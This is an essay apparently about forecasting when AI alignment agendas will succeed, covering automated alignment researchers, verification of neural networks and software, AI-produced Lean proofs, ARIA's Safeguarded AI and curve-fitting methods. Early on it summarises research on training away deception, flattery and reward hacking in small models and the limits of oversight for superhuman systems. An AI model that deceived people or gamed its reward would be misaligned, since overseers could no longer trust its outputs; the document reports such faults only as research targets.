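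Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader assignment in August: to find training methods that reduce ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and making up facts. Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one it closed, averaged over several benchmarks. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Ideas from 28 experienced researchers did worse, but each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents had up to 48 hours and constant feedback.

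These gains seem more robust than those from April. However, Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, and they contrast such faults with scalable oversight, where human judgment is itself unreliable. The only recent report on that harder kind of problem is discouraging. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Jan Leike wrote that Anthropic had focused its oversight research for a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear way to mark the answer, and had not made much progress. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which his team had labels did not benefit from extra reasoning, so techniques that rely on reasoning could not help. If he is right, the team may have been testing its methods on the wrong tasks, and the lack of progress would be only weak evidence against the methods.

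### OpenAI's four-year target

The 2023 weak-to-strong experiments came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 with Leike and Ilya Sutskever in charge. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, the most explicit deadline of any alignment agenda. OpenAI also promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that month. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work. Leike explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that this plan was appealing because a lab can add AI researchers far faster than human ones, just by buying more chips.

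The team lasted less than a year. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the group. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. He moved to Anthropic, where he and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, his co-author on the 2023 study, worked on the April 2026 experiment with AI agents.

OpenAI will almost certainly miss its four-year deadline of July 2027. Leike still described the problem as unsolved in January 2026, and the September warning from OpenAI's chief scientist also suggests that it is. It is harder to say what missing the deadline would show about the original estimate, because the company disbanded the team that the estimate depended on. The work on an automated researcher has gone fairly well, and agents can now do alignment research when a computer can score the results. A forecaster who had tracked only that work would have thought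 the agenda was on schedule, even though the problem the automated researcher was supposed to solve is still open.

### Proofs about neural networks

Verification has a longer record, but it covers three quite different activities: proving things about neural networks, about ordinary software and about mathematics.

To verify a neural network, researchers specify a region of possible inputs and a condition on the output. For an image classifier, the region might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by a tiny amount per pixel, and the condition might be that the label stays the same. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, calculates limits on each neuron's output for all inputs in the region, working layer by layer. If the limits on the final output satisfy the condition, they prove that it holds for the whole region. If they are too loose, the tool splits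 the problem into cases, for example one where a neuron is on and one where it is off, and repeats the calculation for each. Each further split can double the number of cases, and with it the amount of work.

According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the networks and the specifications grew in size and complexity every year from 2020 to 2022. The growth in size has not continued. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the current problems, and the largest network among them is an image classifier that dates from the 2022 contest. A few of the entries show the range:

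| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Every point in a small region gets the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | About 13,000 | Turn advice meets ten conditions |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels do not change the label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 do not change the label |

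Even the largest of these networks, VGG-16, is tiny by current standards. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many. The transformers among them are more relevant, since language models have the same basic design, but the team that proposed them cut them to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify.

For the sentence classifiers, a proof may cover only a small part of the system. One of them recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier sorts the lists. Researchers generate many rewordings of a sentence, draw a box around the resulting lists and use the tools to try to prove that the classifier sorts everything in the box correctly. The proof does not cover the language model or any rewording whose list falls outside the box.

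Size is a crude measure, however, and the field has moved in other ways. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, and the competition grew to eleven teams in 2026. A new version of the competition's specification language can express properties that involve several networks at once. The scores can't measure progress over the years, because the organisers give the best tool on each benchmark 100 points however many problems it solved.

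The aircraft problems would support a better year-to-year comparison because they have hardly changed. Researchers originally needed from seconds to days for each one, and some runs never finished. Tools in the 2026 contest had 116 seconds. A yearly record of the share of problems the best tool solves within a fixed time on fixed hardware would reliably track progress on this narrow task, but it would provide no evidence about networks a million times larger.

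### Proofs about ordinary software

The landmark example for ordinary software is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The proof runs to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including building tools, or roughly half a working day for each line of code. The team expected a similar project to take about six person-years the next time, because much of the groundwork would already exist.

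Nobody has kept a comparable record of effort per line since then, so we don't know how quickly that effort is falling. Engineers do now verify some commercial software. Amazon, for instance, verifies the rules that control access to resources in its cloud using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Meanwhile, the amount of code that needs verifying is growing much faster than before. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilding a 16,000-line biology toolkit without human help. Verifying that toolkit at the seL4 rate would take about 37 person-years.

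### Proofs in mathematics

Mathematics is an example of real acceleration. Progress in Lean was already quick at the start of 2026, when the AI system AxiomProver had just solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a difficult contest for university students. By the end of November, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The clearest comparison between human and machine effort is the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing out the proof so that a computer can check it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had £1 million and five years for the project, and had promised only to reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had formalised a complete proof in 11 days. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, notes that the code runs to 13.4 million lines and that Anthropic may have spent more than he did. Mathematicians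 learned almost nothing new about the theorem, which they had accepted since the 1990s, but the work showed how fast AI could turn thousands of pages of existing mathematics into checked proofs.

A few days later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that the company had written out its results fully in Lean. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

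The proof was about 17 million lines long, and mathematicians confirmed it within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists the four things they checked. First, the statement was the right one, since experts had already written and vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Second, the code compiled. Third, two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Fourth, several independent programs accepted the proof. This last check mattered more than it would have a year earlier, because AI had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a formally verified checker he had just built.

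On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version proves the same theorems and passed all his checks. Progress measured in lines of proof would have fallen by more than 99% in five days, although nothing had gone wrong.

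The field did have a better measure of progress, a list of 100 theorems to formalise that Freek Wiedijk drew up about twenty years ago. Fermat's Last Theorem was the last one left. A graph of how many had been formalised would level off at 100 in September 2026, when the field was moving faster than ever, because there were no theorems left on the list.

### Why cheaper proofs do not supply a specification

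Even if AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, it can't prove that an AI system is safe, because a proof needs an exact statement of what it is supposed to prove and there is none for safe behaviour. Experts have already put an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib.

Even in mathematics, the formal statement being proved can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), another post by Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also discusses a large set of mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed the checker could easily have assumed so.

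Some statements depend on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom recently used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Making sure that Axiom proved the right statement would require reading around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's success in proving it. This is reasonable in mathematics, because a mistake in a definition would often make the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

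For safety, however, a successful proof would not show that the specification was complete. A specification that lists ten kinds of harm and omits an eleventh is easier to satisfy than one that lists all eleven. Some harms are also much harder to define than others. A developer could state precisely that a program never sends a password to an unknown address, but stating that a model never manipulates its users would require a definition of manipulation that held in every conversation, plus a model of how people respond.

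Easier proofs let researchers try more specifications and find the bad ones sooner. But if writing an adequate specification took six years and proving that a system meets it took another four, even instant proofs would only cut the total from ten years to six. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI's role in formalisation but fear that doing it quickly and badly would cause lasting damage.

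### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest attempt to close this gap for AI systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in critical fields, such as running an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped that success would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's proposed actions against a specification.

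In 2025 ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single new organisation to develop the specialised AI needed for this work during 2026 and 2027 (ARIA, 2025). It called off the selection shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI development would soon supply most of what the new organisation was meant to build, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA redirected the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof.

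The agency later dropped another round of funding, for applications in fields such as energy, and turned towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says this was because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper does little good if people can get the same AI without going through it. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example by verifying the software that protects critical infrastructure.

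Each of these decisions looks sensible, but together they leave forecasters without a trend to extrapolate. The programme's tools may well be improving faster than its founders expected, but it has largely set aside the end goal that made it an alignment agenda. Ammann also acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Some of the programme's money therefore goes to helping people write and check specifications and to deciding whose preferences they should reflect, but nobody has a measure of progress on either.

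### Alignment on "easy mode"

Good news about alignment in 2025 made some researchers much more optimistic. According to Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety that December because he thought current methods would be enough. In January 2026, Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Leike was also more optimistic than ever. Automated tests showed Anthropic's models becoming much better aligned over six months, and fairly simple changes to training had nearly eliminated some kinds of misbehaviour.

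Yet Leike warned that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because today's models are not really superhuman. People can read what a model writes, notice when it is wrong and correct the training data. Once models do things that people can't follow, he expects researchers to be trying to raise the score on a test whose contents they can't inspect and whose results they only partly believe. Hubinger and Greenblatt also told Transformer that the real difficulty starts with systems well beyond human ability. If so, a curve fitted to results on current models describes the easier part of the problem, and there is no particular reason to expect the same rate of progress on the harder part.

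Leike argues that developers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest, including aligning a superintelligence. People could check the model's work because they could still understand research done at their own level. A commenter on his post objected that many copies of similar models would share the same subtle errors of judgment, and no independent group would be there to catch them. The plan also depends on people still being able to follow the research. Wen and colleagues could follow every method their agents found, and checking the methods took them far less time than inventing them would have. They expect that to change if developers reward automated researchers only for results.

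## Fitting exponential, logistic and flat curves to a few early results

Suppose an agenda's researchers trust their progress measure and have recorded it three times under the same conditions. Most of the agendas described so far don't have even that, and an agenda with no usable readings needs different methods. With three comparable readings, a forecaster can fit a curve and extend it to estimate a finishing date. That date depends mainly on the kind of curve the forecaster picks, and three readings are rarely enough to pick one.

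### The formulas

In each formula, *t* is the number of years since the first reading and *y*(*t*) is the value of the progress measure at that time.

- **Exponential growth:** *y*(*t*) = *a*·e^(*kt*). The starting value is *a* and the growth rate is *k*. The measure doubles every 0.69 ÷ *k* years, because 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.
- **Logistic growth:** *y*(*t*) = *L* ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))). The ceiling is *L*, and *k* is the growth rate at the very beginning. The inflection point comes at time *t*₀, when the measure stands at half of *L* and is growing fastest.
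- **Linear growth:** *y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*. The starting value is *a*, and *b* is the gain per year.
- **A stall:** *y*(*t*) = *c*, where *c* is the level at which the measure has stuck.

Early results are direct evidence of a curve's starting value and growth rate. A logistic curve's ceiling and inflection point are harder to estimate because they lie on a part of the curve nobody has seen yet.

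### An index that reads 1, 2, 4

Suppose an index, on which 100 means finished, is at 1, 2 and 4 in three successive years. An exponential curve that starts at 1 and doubles every year fits these values perfectly. The logistic curves below have the same starting value and the same *k*, about 0.69.

| Curve | Values in the three years | One year later | Three years later | Finish, counted from the third reading |
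|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 32 | Reaches 100 in 4.6 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 1, 1.98, 3.88 | 7.5 | 24.4 | Reaches 90 in 7.8 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 20 | 1, 1.9, 3.5 | 5.9 | 12.5 | Never passes 20 |
| Straight line, 1.5 a year | 1, 2.5, 4 | 5.5 | 8.5 | Reaches 100 in 64 years |
| Growth, then a stall at 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 4 | Never |

If the deadline is five years after the third reading, the exponential finishes in time. By then the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 has reached 56, the one with a ceiling of 20 has reached 17, and the straight line 11.5.

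None of these curves misses a reading by much more than half a point, so if the index is accurate only to within about half a point, the readings can't rule any of them out. Measurements would have to be much more precise to distinguish some of the curves. In the third year, the exponential and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 differ by 0.12 points. If a single measurement has a standard error of 0.5, the researchers would have to repeat it about 75 times for that difference to equal two standard errors of the average.

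Without measurement error, three equally spaced readings would determine the ceiling of a logistic curve exactly. If the first two are 1 and 2 and the last is *z*, the only logistic curve through them has a ceiling of 4 ÷ (4 − *z*). A last reading of 3.96 gives a ceiling of 100, 3.9 gives 40 and 3.8 gives 20. At exactly 4 the curve has no ceiling, and above 4 no logistic curve fits. If finishing means reaching 100, a difference of 0.16 points in the last reading can therefore change the forecast from eventually finishing to stopping a fifth of the way there.

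### Why early readings do not reveal the ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this happens to S-shaped curves in general (a sigmoid is any S-shaped curve). A logistic curve grows at the rate

*dy*/*dt* = *k* · *y* · (1 − *y*/*L*)

The part *k*·*y* is ordinary exponential growth. The part in brackets is the damping term, which starts close to 1 and falls to 0 as the measure approaches its ceiling. When the index is 4, the damping term is 0.96 if the ceiling is 100 and 0.80 if it is 20. To estimate the ceiling, a forecaster has to detect this slight slowing, which may be smaller than the measurement error.

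That is the favourable case, because it assumes that damping increases steadily from the start. Sandberg and colleagues give an example of a curve that grows purely exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, with damping only after that. Such a curve fits 1, 2, 4 perfectly with a ceiling of 8, 20 or 1,000, and even an unlimited number of perfect readings below the halfway point would not distinguish between these ceilings.

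Real processes can behave like this when the early cases differ from the later ones. The first people to adopt a technology may be unlike the majority who follow, in which case early sales contain no information about how many people will eventually buy it. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. In one, most of the larger group was immune. In the other, none of that group was immune, but the disease took ten days to incubate in them. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. An alignment method could follow a similar pattern if it worked well on simple faults and researchers tried those first.

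### Tests on simulated data

Several people have tested curve-fitting on data they generated themselves, so they knew the right answer. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted a new logistic curve each day as cases accumulated. The estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast, so the bend always seemed about to happen, until the real one arrived around day 20. They also mapped how well different combinations of ceiling and inflection point fitted a noisy S-curve, and found that a very wide range fitted the early data equally well. With more data the range shrank to a narrow band, in which a higher ceiling could compensate for a later bend, and a single best combination emerged only late.

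Constance Crozier, who wrote about the problem earlier, made an animated version of this test. She took an S-curve, added random error to points along it and refitted the curve as each point arrived. The estimates were very poor during the exponential phase, still wrong in the middle stretch with more than 40 points available, and right only once the data had begun to level off.

In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, John D. Cook assumed that the forecaster already knows the data are logistic and wants to estimate only the ceiling, whose true value was 1. He drew 16 points from the curve with a typical error of 0.05 and planned to repeat the fit 1,000 times. The software could not find a best fit with points from the early part of the curve, or with points up to the inflection point. With points up to 88% of the ceiling, the fits worked, but the estimated ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70.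 With points up to 95% of the ceiling, when little growth was left to forecast, the range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18.

One commenter on Cook's post increased the number of early points to 10,000 and used a different statistical method, which estimated the growth rate well but still left the ceiling poorly determined.

One test in *Sigmoids behaving badly* is less encouraging than it looks. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy readings from before the bend of a curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they gave the program the true growth rate. But the program initially assumed that any ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, so its estimate with no data would have been the middle of that range, 1, which is the correct answer.

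The most optimistic results come from the forecaster Theodore Modis, who had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves to historical data by 2007. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) reports that if the data cover about half of the curve and each point is accurate to about 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the truth with 95% confidence. This seems to conflict with Cook's result, but Cook's errors were a fixed size, which swamped the small early values, whereas Modis's were presumably proportional to each value. Sandberg and colleagues note that fixed-size errors do more harm. To use Modis's rule, a forecaster must know that the data cover about half the curve, which already requires a rough idea of the ceiling.

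### Biases and remedies

These fits tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis found that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as it can, and that noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level, which for an index at 4 would be about 8. Forecasters have made similar mistakes with real data. They have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production, which has kept rising. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted that Covid-19 would infect about 14 million people in total, but the count was at least ten times higher by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote.

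Their first remedy is not to forecast with sigmoid fits at all, though they accept that businesses and governments often have to decide on weak evidence. Failing that, they recommend learning as much as possible about the process behind the curve:

- If there is independent evidence for the ceiling, the forecaster can use it instead of estimating one. Some researchers regard fits as reliable once the measure has passed a third of its ceiling, but Sandberg and colleagues would trust this only where the ceiling comes from outside the data.
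- If there is good reason to think the curve is symmetrical, its first half shows what the second half will look like. This helps only after the inflection point.
- If the ceiling comes from an early fit, the forecaster should usually treat it as a minimum. The exception is a process in which damping sets in strongly at the very start, where the fitted ceiling is more likely to be too high.

Modis fits the same data several times, weighting the points differently each time, and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He also thinks a good fit isn't enough to justify an S-curve, and that something must be multiplying while competing for a limited resource. A research agenda might qualify if each result makes the next one easier while the supply of tractable problems runs down. But a forecaster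 would need evidence that this is happening, since a growing team could produce the same early data.

### Short horizons and long ones

An exponential forecast has the advantage that it doesn't require an estimate of the ceiling. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line, which is easy to fit. It also makes the growth rate less sensitive to some measurement errors. If every reading of the index is twice as high as it should be, the doubling time doesn't change, and the finishing date moves by only one doubling time.

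The error in the growth rate matters more the further ahead one looks. Cook's *Trying to fit exponential data* points out that uncertainty that widens steadily on the logarithmic scale widens exponentially on the original one. If the index is growing by between 70% and 130% a year, it will be between 20 and 49 by three years after the third reading, and will reach 100 between 3.9 and 6.1 years after that reading.

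An exponential is also certain to fail eventually on any measure with an upper limit. The one in the example reaches 128 five years after the third reading, on an index that stops at 100. How soon this matters depends on the ceiling. Compared with a logistic curve that has the same starting value and growth rate, the exponential forecast is too high by

(forecast − starting value) ÷ ceiling

One year after the third reading, the exponential forecast exceeds the logistic one by 7% if the ceiling is 100 and by 35% if it is 20. Two years after that, the gaps are 31% and 155%. An exponential is therefore a reasonable choice while its forecast stays far below any plausible ceiling, but a poor one for estimating when an agenda will finish if finishing requires a result near the top of the scale.

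A dispute about AI capabilities shows how hard it is to predict when exponential growth will slow. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR had found that time horizons had grown exponentially since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models and put the inflection point in June 2025, which had already passed. The paper also fitted a second curve, the product of one sigmoid for a model's basic ability and another for its reasoning ability. This curve matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

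The sigmoid's squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because the score used the horizons themselves. The sigmoid had been fitted to those values, while METR had fitted the exponential to their logarithms. Ge and colleagues presented levelling off as a plausible alternative, not as a rigorous forecast.

Growth continued after they published, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the next leading model reached about 12 hours, though the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had solved nearly all of the test. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research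 were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists cases where forecasters predicted too early that a trend would level off. The Wharton forecast comes first, followed by official projections of solar power and of falling birth rates. But Alexander accepts that growth does end. The airspeed record levelled off at about 3,500 km/h, after engineers had exhausted several generations of engine and nobody had enough reason to pay for another.

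Ge and colleagues use their second model to prove that several sigmoids multiplied together can look like continuing rapid growth as long as new ones keep starting. An alignment agenda could similarly progress at a steady rate even though each of its methods levels off, provided that researchers keep finding new methods. A forecaster who extends the overall trend is therefore assuming that researchers will keep making discoveries.

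More data might not have settled the dispute. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results, compared four growth curves, including one that levels off, and found that all four fitted about equally well. Under steady exponential growth, models would be able to do month-long tasks by about September 2028, and under one form of accelerating growth by November 2027. Under the curve that levels off, they would almost never reach month-long tasks. Few alignment agendas have nearly as much data as METR, whose results cover more than 200 tasks.

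### Log-odds for scores with an upper limit

For a score *s* between 0 and 100, there is a transformation that removes the bend in advance:

log-odds = ln(*s* ÷ (100 − *s*))

A score of 50 has log-odds of 0, a score of 90 about 2.2, and a score of 10 about −2.2. Converting scores to log-odds spreads out those near both ends of the scale and turns a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 into a straight line with slope *k*. AI researchers use this conversion routinely. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) includes it among several ways of preparing benchmark scores for prediction, and *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits the equivalent S-curve directly to the scores of leading models.

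In log-odds, the readings 1, 2 and 4 become −4.60, −3.89 and −3.18, which is almost exactly a straight line rising by 0.71 a year. Extended at that rate, the line reaches a score of 50 4.5 years after the last reading, 90 after 7.6 years and 99 after 11 years. Going from 90 to 99 takes about 3.4 years, longer than the 3.1 years from 50 to 90, and a forecaster who extends a straight line through the raw scores will miss this slowdown.

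The log-odds transformation does not help find the ceiling, because it assumes a ceiling of 100. If the method can never score above 20, the log-odds will level off at −1.39.

It also magnifies errors in low scores. An error of half a point either way covers 1.1 units of log-odds around a score of 1, more than a year and a half of progress at the rate above, but only 0.04 units around a score of 50. A score of zero has no log-odds, so researchers have to replace it with a small number, as *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) does when it moves extreme scores away from 0 and 1 on its scale. Replacing a zero with 0.01 instead of 0.1 would add more than three years to the forecast at this rate. For interpretability's strictest tests, where every score is zero, the log-odds would reflect only the number the forecaster chose.

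The transformation also doesn't ensure that equal steps are equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data with a model based on log-odds of success. They found that the difficulty of a task for AI barely increases with its length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An alignment index may have easy stretches like this too, and early progress through one would make the end look closer than it is.

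### Weighing the readings with Bayes' rule

Since the early readings can't select a curve, the choice depends on what the forecaster knows from elsewhere. Bayes' rule is a way of combining that knowledge with new results:

1. List the possible explanations and give each a prior probability, based on evidence other than the readings.
2. For each explanation, work out how likely the new result would be if that explanation were true.
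3. Multiply the two numbers for each explanation, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 100%.

A prior can come from comparable research or from the records of other technologies. Past forecasting errors in those records also show how wide a forecast's margin should be. Suppose a funder has looked at ten earlier agendas and found that three kept growing, four levelled off below their finish line, and three stalled. The first three readings of the index were 1, 2 and 4, and the fourth is 4 again.

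The reading would have been 8 under exponential growth, 5.9 under a logistic curve with a ceiling of 20, and 4 under a stall. Progress is uneven and measurement is imperfect, so suppose that readings typically differ from the curve by about 2 points. If these errors are normally distributed, each curve's likelihood is proportional to e^(−*d*²/8), where *d* is the gap between the predicted and the actual reading.

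| Explanation | Prior | Predicted reading | Relative likelihood of a 4 | Prior × likelihood | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 30% | 8 | 0.14 | 0.041 | 7% |
| Growth towards a ceiling of 20 | 40% | 5.9 | 0.63 | 0.252 | 42% |
| Stall at 4 | 30% | 4 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 51% |

One flat year cuts the probability of exponential growth from 30% to 7%, but does little to distinguish a stall from a low ceiling. A more optimistic funder, who began with 80% on exponential growth and 10% on each alternative, would still give exponential growth a 40% probability after the same result, more than either alternative. The two funders could reasonably disagree about the agenda even after seeing the same data.

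If the typical error were 1 point instead of 2, the probability of exponential growth would be below 1% after a flat year, under either set of priors. A funder who wants to learn from next year's result might therefore benefit from paying for better measurement now, although that would reduce only the part of the error that comes from measuring.

The calculation covers only the three explanations in the table, which don't include a temporary pause like the one in interpretability before sparse autoencoders. A funder who thinks pauses are common should add one as a fourth explanation, which would lower the probability of a permanent stall.

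Alexander suggests that a forecaster who knows nothing about comparable cases use Lindy's law, the rule that a trend tends to last about as long again as it already has. In his version, a trend of age *A* has an *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*) chance of continuing for at least another *B* years, so a seven-year-old trend has a 22% chance of ending within two years. The trend from 1 to 4 is two years old and needs another 4.6 years to reach 100, so its chance of lasting that long is 2 ÷ 6.6, or about 30%.

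This rule is a weak basis for a prior because it assumes that the forecaster has come across the trend at a random point in its life, whereas funders often look at an agenda because it has just begun to produce results. Sandberg and colleagues also advise caution with a closely related rule. Even a small set of comparable agendas is probably a better guide.

### Which further observations help most

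Another year of readings can distinguish exponential growth from a stall, but some other observations are available sooner.

Direct evidence of a ceiling is the most valuable, because it can make curve-fitting unnecessary. A disease can't infect more people than there are in the population, and an engineer could have worked out roughly how fast a ramjet can fly. An alignment method's ceiling is often below a perfect score. If a lie detector recognises only open admissions, and only 20% of deceptive models make them, it can't catch more than 20% of those models, however fast it has improved so far. In weak-to-strong training, researchers estimate a ceiling by training the strong model on correct labels.

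Researchers can also run the same method on models of several sizes in the same year. Suppose it scores 16 on the index for a small model, 8 for one ten times larger and 4 for one a hundred times larger, so that the score halves with each tenfold increase in size. If the score on any given model doubles every year but the newest models also become ten times larger every year, the score on the newest models will stay at 4. A team that reported only its results on a fixed model would show exponential growth, while a funder concerned with the newest models would see no improvement.

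Progress should also be compared with the effort behind it. Suppose five researchers raised the index from 1 to 2 in one year, and ten raised it from 2 to 4 the next. Each year's work gained 0.2 points per researcher, so the exponential growth came entirely from hiring. At ten researchers, the remaining 96 points would take 48 years. To keep doubling the index every year, the team would also have to double every year, reaching 320 people five years later. If the same five people had produced both gains, their output per person would have doubled, as one would expect if each result made the next one easier. The index rises from 1 to 2 to 4 in both cases, but only the second is evidence that the growth could continue without a larger budget.

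## What databases of technology performance show

The funder in the last example took starting probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% from ten invented agendas. A forecaster can replace those figures with ones based on records of how other technologies improved. The best-tested records cover the costs of manufactured products, which differ from research agendas in important ways, so the forecaster has to look at what the records contain before using them.

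### Moore's law and Wright's law

Béla Nagy and collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute assembled the Performance Curve Database from research articles, government reports and market studies. Most entries give a product's unit cost in each year, and many also give the amount produced. The products range from transistors and solar modules to polystyrene and beer.

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general form that forecasters use, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

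cost = *B*·e^(−*μt*)

Here *B* is the starting cost, *t* the time in years and *μ* the rate of improvement. Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft and replaces time with experience. Cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = *B*·*x*^(−*w*)

Here *x* is cumulative production. For solar modules *w* is about 0.38, so each doubling cuts the cost by about 23%.

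In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasts to test Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies. For a series of past years, they fitted each formula to the earlier data only and checked its forecasts against what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. One of the other formulas, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that they left it out of the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

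Four years later, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the two laws on 51 technologies and again found that Wright's law predicted slightly better. Even this small lead is overstated, because they based the Wright's law forecasts on actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

The two laws perform alike because cumulative production usually grows exponentially too. The engineer Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if production experience and cost both follow exponential trends, both laws produce the same forecast. For example, cumulative production of solar modules doubled about every 2.2 years, and their cost fell 23% with each doubling, or about 11% a year. Fitting Moore's law directly to the costs also gives 11%.

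For a funder, however, the two laws have different implications. If Moore's law were the full explanation, an agenda would improve at the same pace whatever anyone spent on it. If Wright's law describes a real cause, and research effort is the equivalent of production, a bigger budget would help the agenda finish sooner. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that production causes the improvement. Falling prices also increase sales, so they could be causing the growth in production instead.

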